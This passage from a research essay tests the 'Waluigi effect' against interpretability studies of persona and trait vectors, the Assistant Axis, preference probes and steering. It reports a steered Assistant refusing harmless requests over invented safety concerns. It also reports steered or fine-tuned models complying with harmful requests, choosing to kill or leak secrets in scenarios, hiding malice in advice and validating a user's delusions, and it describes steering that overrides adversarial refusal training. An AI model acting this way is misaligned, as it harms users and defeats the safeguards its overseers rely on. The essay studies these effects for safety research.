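| Sentiment and political leaning | 0.19 |

So the two ends of a concept share more structure than two different concepts do. Even the lowest of these figures is far above chance. In the smaller Gemma model, whose activations have 2,304 entries, two random sets of ten directions would overlap by about 10/2,304, or 0.004.

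However, some of the overlap between poles probably comes from shared wording. The researchers wrote the sentences in matched pairs that share most of their words, such as "I feel great today" and "I feel bad today". Sentences about sentiment share far fewer words with sentences about politics. Subject matter alone can also produce this kind of overlap. Stances on abortion and on LGBTQ rights, which are related topics rather than opposites, overlapped by about 0.50 at one layer of the smaller Gemma model.

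Overlap also doesn't measure position. Suppose positive reviews lie at (2, y) and negative ones at (−2, y), and only y varies from review to review. Both groups vary in the same direction, so their overlap is 1. It would still be 1 if the groups were at (200, y) and (−200, y). The measurements therefore suggest that opposites vary in similar ways, but they can't show that opposites are close together.

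### Whether one pole reveals the other

If Nardo's argument about description length also held for activations, positive examples alone might reveal the direction in which the negative ones lie. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured something close to this. They took the difference between the average positive and average negative activation, δ, and computed the share of its squared length that falls within the leading directions of a set of examples:

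capture = ‖VVᵀδ‖² / ‖δ‖²

For sentiment on the Gemma models, the ten leading directions from both poles together captured at least 95% of δ, while those from either pole alone captured only about 10%. This suggests that knowing how positive sentences differ from one another helps little in finding the direction from positive to negative.

In a later paper, *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues showed that such gaps depend heavily on the centre. They used 20 directions, five models and larger sets of text, and measured capture on a group of texts that they had left out, such as reviews from a different website. These are the percentages for sentiment, with the positive pole before the slash and the negative pole after it:

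| Model | Both poles | One pole, centred on its own average | One pole, centred between the poles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.5 | 52.3 / 48.4 | 78.1 / 80.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.3 | 54.4 / 52.6 | 76.3 / 77.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 96.0 | 94.0 / 93.8 | 96.5 / 96.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6 | 76.8 / 75.8 | 85.5 / 86.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 42.7 | 21.8 / 11.4 | 48.3 / 49.6 |

With a shared centre, one pole does slightly better than both together. A small example shows why. If two positive reviews are at (2, 9) and (2, 11), and two negative ones are at (−2, 9) and (−2, 11), the poles differ only along the first coordinate. The positive reviews are at (0, −1) and (0, 1) when measured from their own average, so they vary only along the second coordinate and capture none of the difference. They are at (2, −1) and (2, 1) when measured from the shared centre, (0, 10), so their leading direction is the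 first coordinate, which captures all of the difference.

Finding the shared centre required the negative reviews, so measuring the positive reviews from that centre adds information about the negative ones. The result therefore doesn't show that the positive reviews contain this information on their own. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues prove a simple version of this point by showing that a conceptor made from the positive average alone, measured from the midpoint of the poles, is identical to one made from both averages.

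The column for a pole's own average is therefore the better guide to what one pole reveals about the other. Its values range from 11% on OLMo to 94% on Qwen, while 20 random directions would capture at most 1%. One pole carries some information about the other, perhaps because some positive reviews are more glowing than others and so vary along the same axis. But high capture only means that the axis lies somewhere within the span of 20 directions, so someone would still have to find it and choose its sign.

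The choice of centre hardly mattered for political stances. On the smaller Gemma model, both poles together captured 51.7% of the difference, and each pole centred on its own average captured about 50%.

### Characters that differ in one trait

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared whole characters in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*. They removed different weights from Llama-2-13B to leave a smaller network for each of several Myers–Briggs personality types. Each type has four letters, and each letter is one of two opposites, such as I for introvert or E for extravert. The sets of weights kept for opposite letters differed by only 0.75% to 1.34% on average.

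Activations were also very similar for types that differ in one letter:

| Pair | Cosine at layer 25 | Cosine at layer 39 |
|---|---|---|
| INFJ and INFP | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| ISTJ and ESTJ | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Original model and INFJ | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Original model and INFP | 0.44 | 0.83 |

This is weaker evidence that opposites are near each other than it looks. As with the 0.92 for the two doctors, a large component shared by all the networks would push every cosine towards 1. The pruned networks have also lost many of the same weights, which could explain why they resemble each other more than they resemble the original. And the types in each pair differ in only one letter of four, while the closest equivalent of a waluigi for INFJ is ESTP, which differs in all four.

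These two pairs are also among the cases where the method failed to produce the intended type. Ye and colleagues attribute the failures to the small gaps between types, which let the output shift to a neighbouring type. Closeness may therefore mean that the model barely distinguishes two characters. The model could then confuse them, but this doesn't mean it can play each one clearly and switch between them.

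In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) gave statements from 14 personas to Llama 3 8B and looked for the activation entries that best identified each persona. Four of the personas were political: conservative, liberal, opposed to immigration and opposed to LGBTQ rights. The conservative and the liberal shared the most entries, although one might have expected the conservative to share more with the opponent of immigration.

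This fits the idea that opposites share structure. But the conservative and liberal statements both express a general political outlook, while the other two personas each concern a single issue, and that difference could produce the same pattern. Two personas can also be identified by the same entries without having similar values on them. Cintas and colleagues conclude that political views are encoded more distinctly than ethical ones, because each political persona had more entries of its own.

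They also measured how far apart statements that match a persona are from statements that don't. In the last layer, the distance was between 27.2 and 27.6 for each of the Big Five traits. These distances can't show whether opposites are near each other, because the measurement includes no third character for comparison. The statements that don't match also aren't necessarily opposites. The paper warns that its labels mark whether a behaviour is present, not its position on an axis.

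### Opposed values on a circle

The study closest to a test of opposites against unrelated items concerns human values. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, started from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which arranges values in a circle. Compatible values such as achievement and power are close together, while conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity are far apart. With 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart, the predicted similarity of two values n steps apart is

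cos(n × 18°)

Neighbouring values should have a similarity of 0.95, values five steps apart should have 0, and values ten steps apart should have −1.

Abootorabi and colleagues made each vector by contrasting answers that express a value with answers meant to be neutral about it. This contrast didn't put opposed values at opposite ends by design, whereas the method for Big Five vectors may have. They then subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one. On the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the cosines between ordinary difference-of-means vectors had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the predictions. The best of their seven methods reached 0.51.

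The centring and subtraction seem to matter a great deal here too. Among difference-of-means vectors, the average cosine was 0.39 higher for pairs of values in the same family than for pairs in opposed groups. In the model's raw activations, the gap was only 0.0009, so from the raw cosines alone, opposed values would look almost as close as related ones.

The positive correlations suggest that the directions for opposed values are farther apart than those for unrelated values, which counts against opposites being near each other. But the correlations don't establish this. Suppose all related pairs had a cosine of 0.4 and all other pairs, whether unrelated or opposed, had −0.1. The correlation with the circle would still be positive, and the gap between related and opposed pairs would be 0.5, even though opposed pairs would be no farther apart than unrelated ones.

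Another of their measures does separate unrelated values from opposed ones. It assigns a distance of 1 to pairs of values in the same family, 2 to pairs in the same larger group, 5 to unrelated pairs and 10 to opposed pairs. For difference-of-means vectors, these distances had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the cosines. Because that figure pools all four classes, it doesn't show whether the cosines differ between unrelated and opposed pairs. Averaging the cosines separately for those two classes would show this for these vectors.

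Abootorabi and colleagues also compared the base model with its instruction-tuned version. This comparison matters here because the Waluigi effect is a claim about what training changes. For difference-of-means vectors, the gap between related and opposed values fell from 0.39 to 0.26 after tuning, which could mean that opposed values moved closer together or that related values moved apart. With the best method, the gap hardly changed (0.395 before and 0.393 after).

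The results also depend on how researchers make the vectors. Some methods adjust a vector by trial and error until it produces the desired answers, instead of averaging activations. On the base model, one of these methods raised the rate of value-aligned answers by 9.6 percentage points, close to the 11.7 points for difference-of-means vectors, but its vectors had no significant correlation with the circle. So two sets of vectors can steer about equally well but differ in which values are close together.

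### Rankings of many characters

If activation distance is at all related to how characters behave, similar characters should be closer together than dissimilar ones. Xu and colleagues tested this with their 2,000 characters, about 1,500 of them invented people and 500 from literature. The model answered 40 questions as each character, and the researchers averaged the activations at the last token of each answer and subtracted the model's activations without a persona.

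They then assembled 10,000 triplets, each with one character, a second that behaves similarly and a third that behaves very differently. The third was at least three times as far from the first in behaviour as the second was. They counted how often the second was also closer to the first in activations, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Distance measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
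|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Cosine | 61.5% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| Geodesic | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

A geodesic distance is measured along a chain of neighbouring characters rather than in a straight line, and steps in unusual directions count as longer than steps in common ones. It did better than the other measures but was still wrong for about a third of the triplets. So even if an inverted character were close to the original in activations, this would be weak evidence that the two behave alike.

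The geodesic measure follows a path through actual characters, so two characters that are close in a straight line may be far apart by this measure if hardly any others lie between them. Xu and colleagues found that fictional characters and those with rare combinations of traits tended to be in such sparse regions. If an inverted persona is one of these characters, it could be close to the original persona in a straight line but far from it by the geodesic measure.

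Other rankings start from a particular character. Lu and colleagues ranked 275 roles by their cosine similarity to the default Assistant. The closest included the generalist, the interpreter and the synthesizer. The five least similar were:

- Gemma 2 27B: fool, zealot, poet, hoarder, narcissist
- Qwen 3 32B: poet, leviathan, pirate, comedian, eldritch
- Llama 3.3 70B: procrastinator, fool, hoarder, narcissist, zealot

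A few of these are unpleasant, but most are silly, theatrical or not human. The roles also included a saboteur, which isn't in the bottom five on any model. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a competent villain, unlike a fool, keeps much of what makes the Assistant distinctive. But the saboteur could still be sixth from the bottom, and it isn't the Assistant with its morals reversed.

*Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) compressed the activations in three different ways, then looked for the traits nearest to a cluster of socially undesirable ones. With principal component analysis, the nearest traits were competitive, confident, determined, bold and tenacious. t-SNE, which mainly preserves which points are close neighbours, gave an entirely different list: vindictive, machiavellian, independent, manipulative and self-centered.

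The first list would support the view that vices lie just beyond virtues, and the second would support the view that vices cluster with other vices. With a third method, UMAP, the nearest traits were again mostly vices. Since the answer depends on the compression method, researchers should measure distances in the original activations or at least show that several methods agree.

### A direct test

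None of these studies tests whether a character is nearer to its opposite than to an unrelated character. The experiment wouldn't be hard to run, because Xu and colleagues' characters could be used for comparison, and extracting activations for all of them took only about 45 minutes per model.

One of their characters is a conflict-averse paediatrician who prioritises harmony. Researchers could write an inverted version who enjoys conflict and stirs it up, and have the model answer the same questions as each character. They could then rank all the characters, including the inverted one, by distance from the original. If the inverted version usually ranked among the nearest few percent across a hundred or so such pairs, opposites would be near each other in the sense that the Waluigi inference requires.

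However, two paediatricians might be close only because they share a job. The test therefore needs a third version that keeps the job and changes something unrelated, such as a paediatrician who is obsessed with sailing. If the quarrelsome paediatrician is nearer to the original than an unrelated character is, but no nearer than the sailor, the nearness comes from what the characters share, not from their being opposites. The waluigi would then be only one of many slightly different characters around a luigi.

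The wording also needs a control, because "avoids conflict" and "enjoys conflict" share a word, which could bring their activations closer together, as in the matched sentences about feeling great or bad. Researchers could write the descriptions in different words and include a paraphrase of the original character to show how close two versions of the same character are. They should also report straight-line distance as well as cosine, and compute the cosine after subtracting the average activation of all the other characters. Finally, they should include versions with several traits reversed, since the rough calculation predicts that nearness disappears as more traits flip.

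Running the test on a base model and its post-trained version would show whether post-training had brought the opposite closer. Lu and colleagues used a suitable method on Gemma 2 27B. They gave the base model the text that the post-trained model had written in each role and recorded the base model's activations. Because both models process the same text, a change in the opposite's ranking would come from the models and not from differences in what they wrote.

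## Whether reversing a direction inverts a whole character

Reversing an honesty vector can at best turn an honest Assistant into a dishonest one. An evil twin would also need the opposites of the Assistant's other valued traits, along with the same abilities.

Researchers might use vectors to produce an inverted character in two ways. They could reverse each valued trait separately, which works only if the traits are separable. Or they could reverse one direction that all the valued traits share, which works only if the traits flip together and competence doesn't change.

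Suppose each trait has a vector of length 1, and the vectors for honesty and kindness have a cosine similarity of r. Subtracting c units of the honesty vector moves the model's activations by −cr along the kindness vector. If r is 0, kindness doesn't change. If r is 0.8, subtracting two units of honesty also removes 1.6 units of kindness, and if r is negative, the less honest model becomes kinder. Traits can be reversed one at a time only if r is near 0 for every pair. Subtracting one vector can reverse all the valued traits and leave competence unchanged only if r is near 1 between the valued traits and near 0 between each of them and competence.

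Feng and colleagues describe their trait directions as approximately orthogonal, which would favour reversing traits one by one, although several pairs in their matrix have large cosines. Combining vectors can also fail. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* steered 171 pairs of traits together. The combination sometimes collapsed when both were traits that steering could strengthen, but never when the model already showed one of the two by default. An evil twin combines several traits that the Assistant doesn't normally show, so it is the riskier kind.

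### Where the Assistant sits among 275 roles

Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis study, from January 2026, is relevant to whether traits flip together because it looks for the directions along which whole characters differ. The researchers listed 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions as each role, under five system prompts. One question was how they view people who take credit for others' work.

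A judge model separated answers that fully played the role from those in which the speaker still identified as an AI. The researchers averaged the activations for each group, which gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model. They then subtracted the mean role vector and applied principal component analysis. Four components accounted for 70% of the variance on Gemma, eight on Qwen and 19 on Llama. Because so few components account for most of the variance across hundreds of roles, many differences between characters must be correlated.

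The first component was much the same in all three models, with consultants, reviewers and evaluators at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The default Assistant was only 3% of the way in from the nearer end of the range on this component, compared with between 27% and 50% on each of the next nine.

Reversing all of a character's coordinates, measured from the average role, would leave it near the middle of any component where it started near the middle. Reversing the Assistant's coordinates would therefore change it mostly on the first component. The roles at the opposite end of that component from the Assistant were bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile and actor on Qwen, and ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan and bard on Llama. These roles are unlike an assistant, but they aren't its moral opposites.

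Qwen's third component looks more like a moral axis, with caregivers, counselors and healers at one end and hackers, spies, saboteurs and smugglers at the other. But "robot" is also at the saboteurs' end, and Lu and colleagues tentatively label the component empathetic to blunt. The Assistant has an intermediate position on it, so reversing the Assistant's coordinates wouldn't move it to the saboteurs' end.

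When the researchers repeated the analysis with vectors for 240 traits, some valued traits did flip together. On Llama, the first component runs from diplomatic, supportive, conscientious, strategic and earnest to flippant, impulsive, visceral, petty and bitter. Because "strategic" is at the good end, moving towards the bad end should make a character worse at planning as well as nastier, unlike the evil twin that worries people, which plans well.

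Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis itself as a difference of means:

Assistant Axis = mean(default Assistant) − mean(fully played roles)

At the middle layer, the Assistant direction's cosine similarity with the first role component was above 0.71 in every model. The roles averaged to compute the direction include healers as well as saboteurs, so there was little reason to expect an inverted Assistant at its opposite end.

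### What steering away from the Assistant produced

The researchers told the models to play 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions like "What is your name?" Without steering, the models usually took on the job but still identified as an AI. Moderate steering away from the Assistant made them lose that identity. Llama became human and nonhuman characters about equally often, Gemma more often became nonhuman ones, and Qwen more often became human ones, such as an economist born in São Paulo.

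Stronger steering produced mystical and theatrical speech. Llama's output in the role of a planner gave the name Ka'zion and described gazing into the whispers of the cosmos. Gemma's output in the role of a judge described the speaker as the gavel and the scale of justice.

None of these characters is an evil twin, but the questions were unlikely to reveal malice because they covered only who the model was, where it came from, and whether it was a language model or playing a role.

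A second test paired prompts that assigned a harmful character with questions that invited a harmful answer, making 1,100 combinations. Unsteered models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given only the question. Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers considerably, and steering away increased them slightly. There was little room for an increase, and the prompt had already supplied the harmful character. A better test of whether the axis has an evil end would steer away from the Assistant and ask the harmful questions without such a prompt.

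The clearest evidence that reversing a direction doesn't invert a whole character comes from comparing an angel with a demon. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen to play each of the 275 roles and answer an unrelated question, then followed up with one of 440 harmful requests. They measured the first answer's position on the Assistant Axis and how often the second answer was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance from the Assistant accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmfulness. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so something other than this axis must separate them.

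Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the Assistant persona makes harmful traits possible, which is weaker than saying it makes them likely. They also tried capping, which raises an activation's component along the axis whenever it falls below a set minimum. On Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to the character prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. Keeping a model near the Assistant does seem to protect it, but capping could be blocking many different characters rather than a single opposite of the Assistant.

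The study's long conversations show how varied the harmful characters can be. In one, a simulated user confided in Qwen about a traumatic experience and withdrew from other people. Qwen drifted away from the Assistant end of the axis and promised to be with the user forever. In another, it told a user with growing delusions that they were a pioneer of a new kind of mind. Both responses were dangerous because they were too warm and agreeable, and reversing kindness would be unlikely to produce that.

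### The same axis in base models

To check whether post-training had created these directions, Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using the post-trained model's role-playing answers. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the post-trained model's, and the default Assistant was again at one end of the first. The base model evidently represents the differences between roles in much the same way. Since it was given text the post-trained model had written, this doesn't show how readily it would play the roles itself.

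The researchers also steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, with Assistant Axes taken from their post-trained versions. Base models don't follow instructions, so they had the models complete phrases such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". When steered towards the Assistant, the models described more therapists and consultants, used words like "friendly" and "kind" more often, and described fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. In a base model, then, the axis separates helpful professionals from spiritual figures more than it separates good people from bad ones.

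The axis, including the end opposite the Assistant, seems to have existed before post-training. Post-training moved the model's usual character towards the Assistant end and added associations such as being an AI. Lu and colleagues didn't compare how strongly the base and post-trained models must be steered to reach the opposite end, so their results can't show whether post-training made any character easier to elicit.

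### Reversing a scale of good and bad

A defender of the Waluigi inference could reply that the Assistant Axis is the wrong axis to reverse. Perhaps a model has an internal scale for how much its current character likes something, and an evil character uses the same scale but rates cruelty high and helping people low. Reversing that scale would then change a whole set of preferences without changing the character's knowledge.

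Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such a scale. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and computed a utility for each task from the choices. They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts a task's utility from the activation x at the end of the request:

predicted utility = w · x + b

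The list of weights, w, is called the preference vector. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

To see what an evil character does to this scale, they took 500 harmful requests and wrote a harmless version of each on the same topic. Each request came with an answer that carried it out. Gemma processed these as the default Assistant and as Damien Kross, a character who enjoys other people's suffering. The researchers also fitted a probe to a separate text-encoding model that read the same conversations, in case the wording alone explained the result. These are the average scores for harmful requests minus the scores for harmless ones:

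| Character | Preference vector | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Default Assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Damien Kross | +1.15 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the preference vector scores harmful requests above harmless ones, but the text encoder does not. This is the best evidence that a character can reverse its evaluations on a shared scale.

The vector w is the same in both rows; the prompt changed the model's activations, which reversed the order of two scores. If Gemma simply reversed the Assistant's evaluations, the second score would be +4.52, but it is only about a quarter of that. The sign changed only on Gemma, and only after the model had read the answer. At the end of the request, and on Qwen at both points, the gap shrank but kept its sign.

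The result for truth was more symmetrical. With Gemma as the Assistant, true statements scored 1.9 standard deviations above false ones. When the prompt made the model a compulsive liar, true statements scored 1.84 below. But the text encoder's scores could also change sign when a prompt called for lies, so the prompt's wording may explain part of the reversal.

The choices of the evil persona, Damien Kross, weren't the reverse of the Assistant's either. Across tasks, their utilities had a correlation of −0.146, where a perfect reversal would give −1. Some of the difference is to be expected, since an evil persona needn't dislike mathematics just because the Assistant likes it. But a persona that reversed only the Assistant's morals should put the Assistant's least favourite tasks near the top. Among the tasks with well-measured utilities, the Assistant's bottom three were all harmful, such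 as bribing employees to leak information. Two of Kross's top three were requests to reply to earnest remarks, one about standing up for one's beliefs and one about renewable energy.

Steering with the preference vector tests reversal more directly. When Gilg and colleagues added the vector to one task's description and subtracted it from another's, they could make Gemma choose either task almost at will, under every persona they tried. In open-ended conversation, the effect depended on the character. With Damien Kross, adding the vector raised a judge's evilness score from 3.14 to 4.9, and subtracting it made the answers sound more like the Assistant's.

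The default Assistant's evilness score stayed at 1.02, the bottom of the scale, whether the researchers added or subtracted the vector, but the Assistant changed in other ways. Subtracting the vector made it overcautious, and it refused harmless requests because of safety concerns it had invented. Adding the vector made it turn down some work as beneath it, but also raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%.

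This makes sense if the vector represents how much the current character likes something. Reversing it makes the Assistant dislike what it would otherwise accept. Turning the Assistant into Damien Kross requires changing which things it likes, and the sign of this vector doesn't control that.

Characters that come from training may not share the scale at all. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist that picked the harmful task 78% of the time. The Assistant's preference vector correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's vector correlated at +0.05 with the Assistant's. Correlations between prompted personas on Gemma were typically 0.4 to 0.7. On the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, however, a vector from the ordinary model predicted the preferences of a version trained to hide malice in helpful-looking advice, with a correlation of 0.25. Gilg and colleagues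 suggest that small models may represent different characters' preferences in a shared space, while larger models represent them separately. If so, the case for a single reversible scale is weakest for large models and trained characters, which matter most for the Waluigi effect.

### Trait vectors that change with the character

The inference also assumes that a trait's direction stays the same when the character changes. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* tested this by re-extracting trait vectors while the model was prompted with a different persona. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness differed materially between personas. These differences were accompanied by changes in how steering affected behaviour and how well the vectors worked as detectors. Gilg and colleagues cite similar work by Lampinen and colleagues, in which features such as factuality reorganised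 during a conversation to fit the role the model was playing.

Suppose the honesty vectors for the Assistant and a villain have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.5. Subtracting one unit of the Assistant's vector from the villain moves it only 0.5 units back along its own honesty vector. It also moves the villain about 0.87 units at right angles to that vector, with unintended effects.

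An honesty vector extracted from the Assistant describes how honest and dishonest answers differ while the model is more or less the Assistant. Subtracting a little of it may well produce an Assistant that lies. But if the subtraction turned the model into a different character, the vector would no longer be a good guide to that character's honesty. The same is true of vectors for the Assistant's other traits, so the errors could add up as the character changes. Even if a small subtraction reverses a trait in the Assistant, that result therefore can't be extrapolated linearly to a whole inverted persona.

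### Characters built from signs

Some researchers have built characters from signed trait vectors, much as Nardo's argument imagines. *Persona Non Grata* used a vector for each Big Five trait, scaled to length 1, and steered with their sum:

h′ = h + α Σ dₜvₜ

Here dₜ is +1 for the high end of trait t and −1 for the low end. A character high in conscientiousness and agreeableness has dₜ = +1 for both traits, and its opposite has −1 for both. The study gave models the same characters through system prompts and compared how often the models answered harmful requests.

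On Llama-3.1-8B, the conscientious and agreeable character was among the safest when it came from a prompt. When it came from adding the vectors for those two traits, it was the most dangerous of all, more so than the characters built the same way to be manipulative or psychopathic. When both methods expressed the character about equally strongly, the model gave unsafe answers 3.8% of the time with the prompt and 81.8% with the vectors.

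*Persona Non Grata* attributes this partly to the direction that makes a model refuse. On Llama, the conscientiousness vector points away from that direction, so adding the vector weakens refusals regardless of what conscientiousness means. This explanation fits combinations of traits and other models less well. The answers were coherent and on topic, so garbled text doesn't explain the result.

On other models, the vectors failed to reproduce the characters in a different way. On Gemma-3-27B, a prompt for a psychopathic character led to unsafe answers 53.3% of the time. With vectors, the rate was between 9.5% and 11.7% for every character, so the choice of signs made little difference. On Qwen3.5-27B, the rates with vectors ranged from 1.5% to 5.2%.

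The activations differed too. At the layers most relevant to safety, prompting with a character description alone and prompting with the description plus example dialogues produced activations with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92. The similarity between prompted and steered versions of the same character was only 0.11 to 0.20. Steering with the right signs evidently doesn't put the model in the same state as prompting for the character.

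Signs also leave out much of what makes a character. *Persona Non Grata* gives its Machiavellian and its narcissist the same Big Five profile, so the formula produces the same vector for both. A prompt can distinguish them by describing strategic manipulation for the Machiavellian and self-importance for the narcissist. Nardo's argument allows for many more than five traits, but each extra trait adds a vector that could affect refusal or interfere with the other vectors.

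Changing a model's weights may combine traits more reliably. *Persona Cartography: Charting Language Model Personality* trained small add-ons to the weights of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, one for each Big Five trait. It reports that simple arithmetic on the add-ons can amplify, suppress and combine traits, which supports the idea that traits have some separable parts. The method would also support the idea that a whole character can be inverted if reversing several add-ons at once changed the intended traits without affecting the model's knowledge or other traits.

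### Automated grading and bundled associations

The automated-grading experiment on LessWrong seems at first to show that reversing a vector flips a whole character. The vector, made for Qwen3.6-27B, came from comparing prompts saying that a script would check the answer with prompts saying that a person would evaluate it. Neither set mentioned morals, but steering towards the script made the model more willing to let someone die in one fictional scenario and to leak company secrets in another. The model also gave more false answers and became less agreeable. Steering towards the human evaluator generally had the opposite effects.

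However, the model didn't become worse in every way. In text-based adventure games, steering towards the script increased killing and the pursuit of power but reduced deception and manipulation. A consistently evil character would have no reason to become more honest as it killed more. Steering towards the script also slightly improved the model's behaviour in a blackmail scenario.

A commenter pointed out that the prompts differed in both the grader and the criterion, since a script checked for a correct answer while a person rated overall quality. The commenter then separated these two differences and steered with each. The table shows how often the model chose to kill in the scenario and its power-seeking score on ordinary questions, which was 19 out of 100 without steering.

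| Vector, at strength 0.3 | Killing, subtracted | Killing, added | Power-seeking, added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 84% | 33 |
| Script versus human only | 32% | 74% | 42 |
| Correctness versus quality only | 22% | 92% | 13 |
| Random | 54% | 36% | 24 |

The correctness vector produced the most killing but lowered the scores for power-seeking and psychopathy, so even traits that seem to belong to the same villainous character can move in opposite directions. The random vector also had sizeable effects. In the leaking scenario, the model leaked secrets 94% of the time when the commenter subtracted it and 48% when they added it. Because the commenter tested only one random vector, it is hard to know how much of any single result comes from the meaning of the direction.

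The commenter also made a vector for ruthless versus ethical behaviour, and its cosine similarity with the grading vector was only 0.018. Vectors can have similar effects without pointing the same way, but such a low similarity is no evidence that the researchers had found the model's ethics vector and reversed it. A better explanation is that Qwen's training associated automated checks with several habits, such as treating a task as a game to win, and that adding the grading vector brings out those habits together. A direction can therefore change many traits at once even if reversing it doesn't produce a generally opposite character.

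A follow-up experiment tested the earlier guess that misalignment is the opposite of a human evaluator. The researchers made a new vector by comparing prompts that mentioned a human evaluator with prompts that mentioned no evaluator. Steering towards the human still made the model behave better in the scenarios about killing and leaking, but steering away didn't make it behave worse. The harm in those scenarios therefore seems to have come from adding the script.

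## Whether prompts and training reach the opposite character easily

The Waluigi claim is about what users can bring out with prompts and developers with training. Even if reversing a vector cleanly turned the Assistant into its evil opposite, that would not show whether a prompt or a little training would do the same.

### States that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost never puts a model in a state that a prompt could produce. Their proof relies on the number of possible prompts being finite, since a model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Each prompt produces a single activation at a given layer and position, so these activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a difference-of-means vector moves the activation off one of these points, and the probability that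 it lands exactly on another is zero.

This rules out only exact matches. A number picked at random between 0 and 1 almost surely has infinitely many decimals, but rounding it to ten decimal places gives a number extremely close to it. A prompt that brought the model similarly close to the steered state would probably produce the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

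Their experiments are more informative. They steered three small models by subtracting a refusal vector or adding an evil one. Then, at each position in the prompt, they tried every token in the vocabulary to find the one whose activation was closest to the steered activation. On unsteered activations, this search recovers the original prompt. On steered activations, no token produced a close match, and the nearest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt. For example, a steered Llama model told someone who wanted to get ahead at work not to hesitate to sabotage others. The search returned the same question, which the model answered without steering by giving the usual advice about setting clear goals.

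The search considers only prompts of the same length as the original, which rules out adding "You are evil" before the question. For refusal, the researchers also tried much longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of the model complying with harmful requests. With 32 or more examples the model often complied, but its activations were farther from the steered ones than with no examples. The prompt and the vector therefore produced similar behaviour through different internal states. *Persona Non Grata* found the same kind of mismatch for whole characters.

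Different states can still produce the same behaviour, so a mismatch doesn't show that prompts can't reach the villain. But success with a vector doesn't show that they can, either. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple text trick, which forces the answer to begin with "Here". These are the shares of harmful requests that got an answer:

| Model | No attack | "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
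| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| The same model after adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

Steering breaks both models, while the text trick breaks only one. Somebody who had seen only the last column couldn't have guessed which.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) attributes part of the gap between steering and prompting to steering strength. Popular steering methods apply the same strength at every token, while a prompt's influence varies from token to token. Varying the strength along a single direction made steering work better, including for personas, though complex instructions still needed a prompt. A persona's direction may therefore be roughly right even when steering along it at a constant strength puts the model in an unnatural state.

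### The size of the push

Strong enough steering can produce almost any behaviour. Suppose a model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final activation with a vector for that word. If w is the vector for "plant", adding αw to the activation raises the score of "plant" by α‖w‖². With a large enough α, the model will say "plant" whatever the question, unless another word's vector extends even further in the direction of w. This wouldn't show that the model was close to a plant-obsessed character before steering.

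Steering can also produce more misalignment than training does. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on harmful advice, and at most 35% of their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Adding a single direction to Gemma 3 27B, without any harmful training, made 62% of its answers misaligned.

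A fair test would measure how large a push each persona needs. Let c(P) be the smallest push, as a fraction of the typical length of the activations, at which half of the model's answers show persona P and still make sense. Then compute

R = c(inverted persona) / median c(unrelated personas)

If R is below 1, the inverted persona is easier to reach than a typical unrelated one. Researchers could test Nardo's claim about training by computing R for the base model and again after post-training to see whether R falls.

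The ratio is needed because post-training may change how easily a model moves in any direction. Suppose the inverted persona needs a push of 0.20 before post-training and 0.15 after it, while unrelated personas go from 0.20 to 0.10. All of them have become easier to reach, but R has risen from 1 to 1.5, so the inverted persona has become harder to reach relative to the others. Researchers should also try several vectors for each persona and keep the best, because a badly made vector needs a larger push for any persona.

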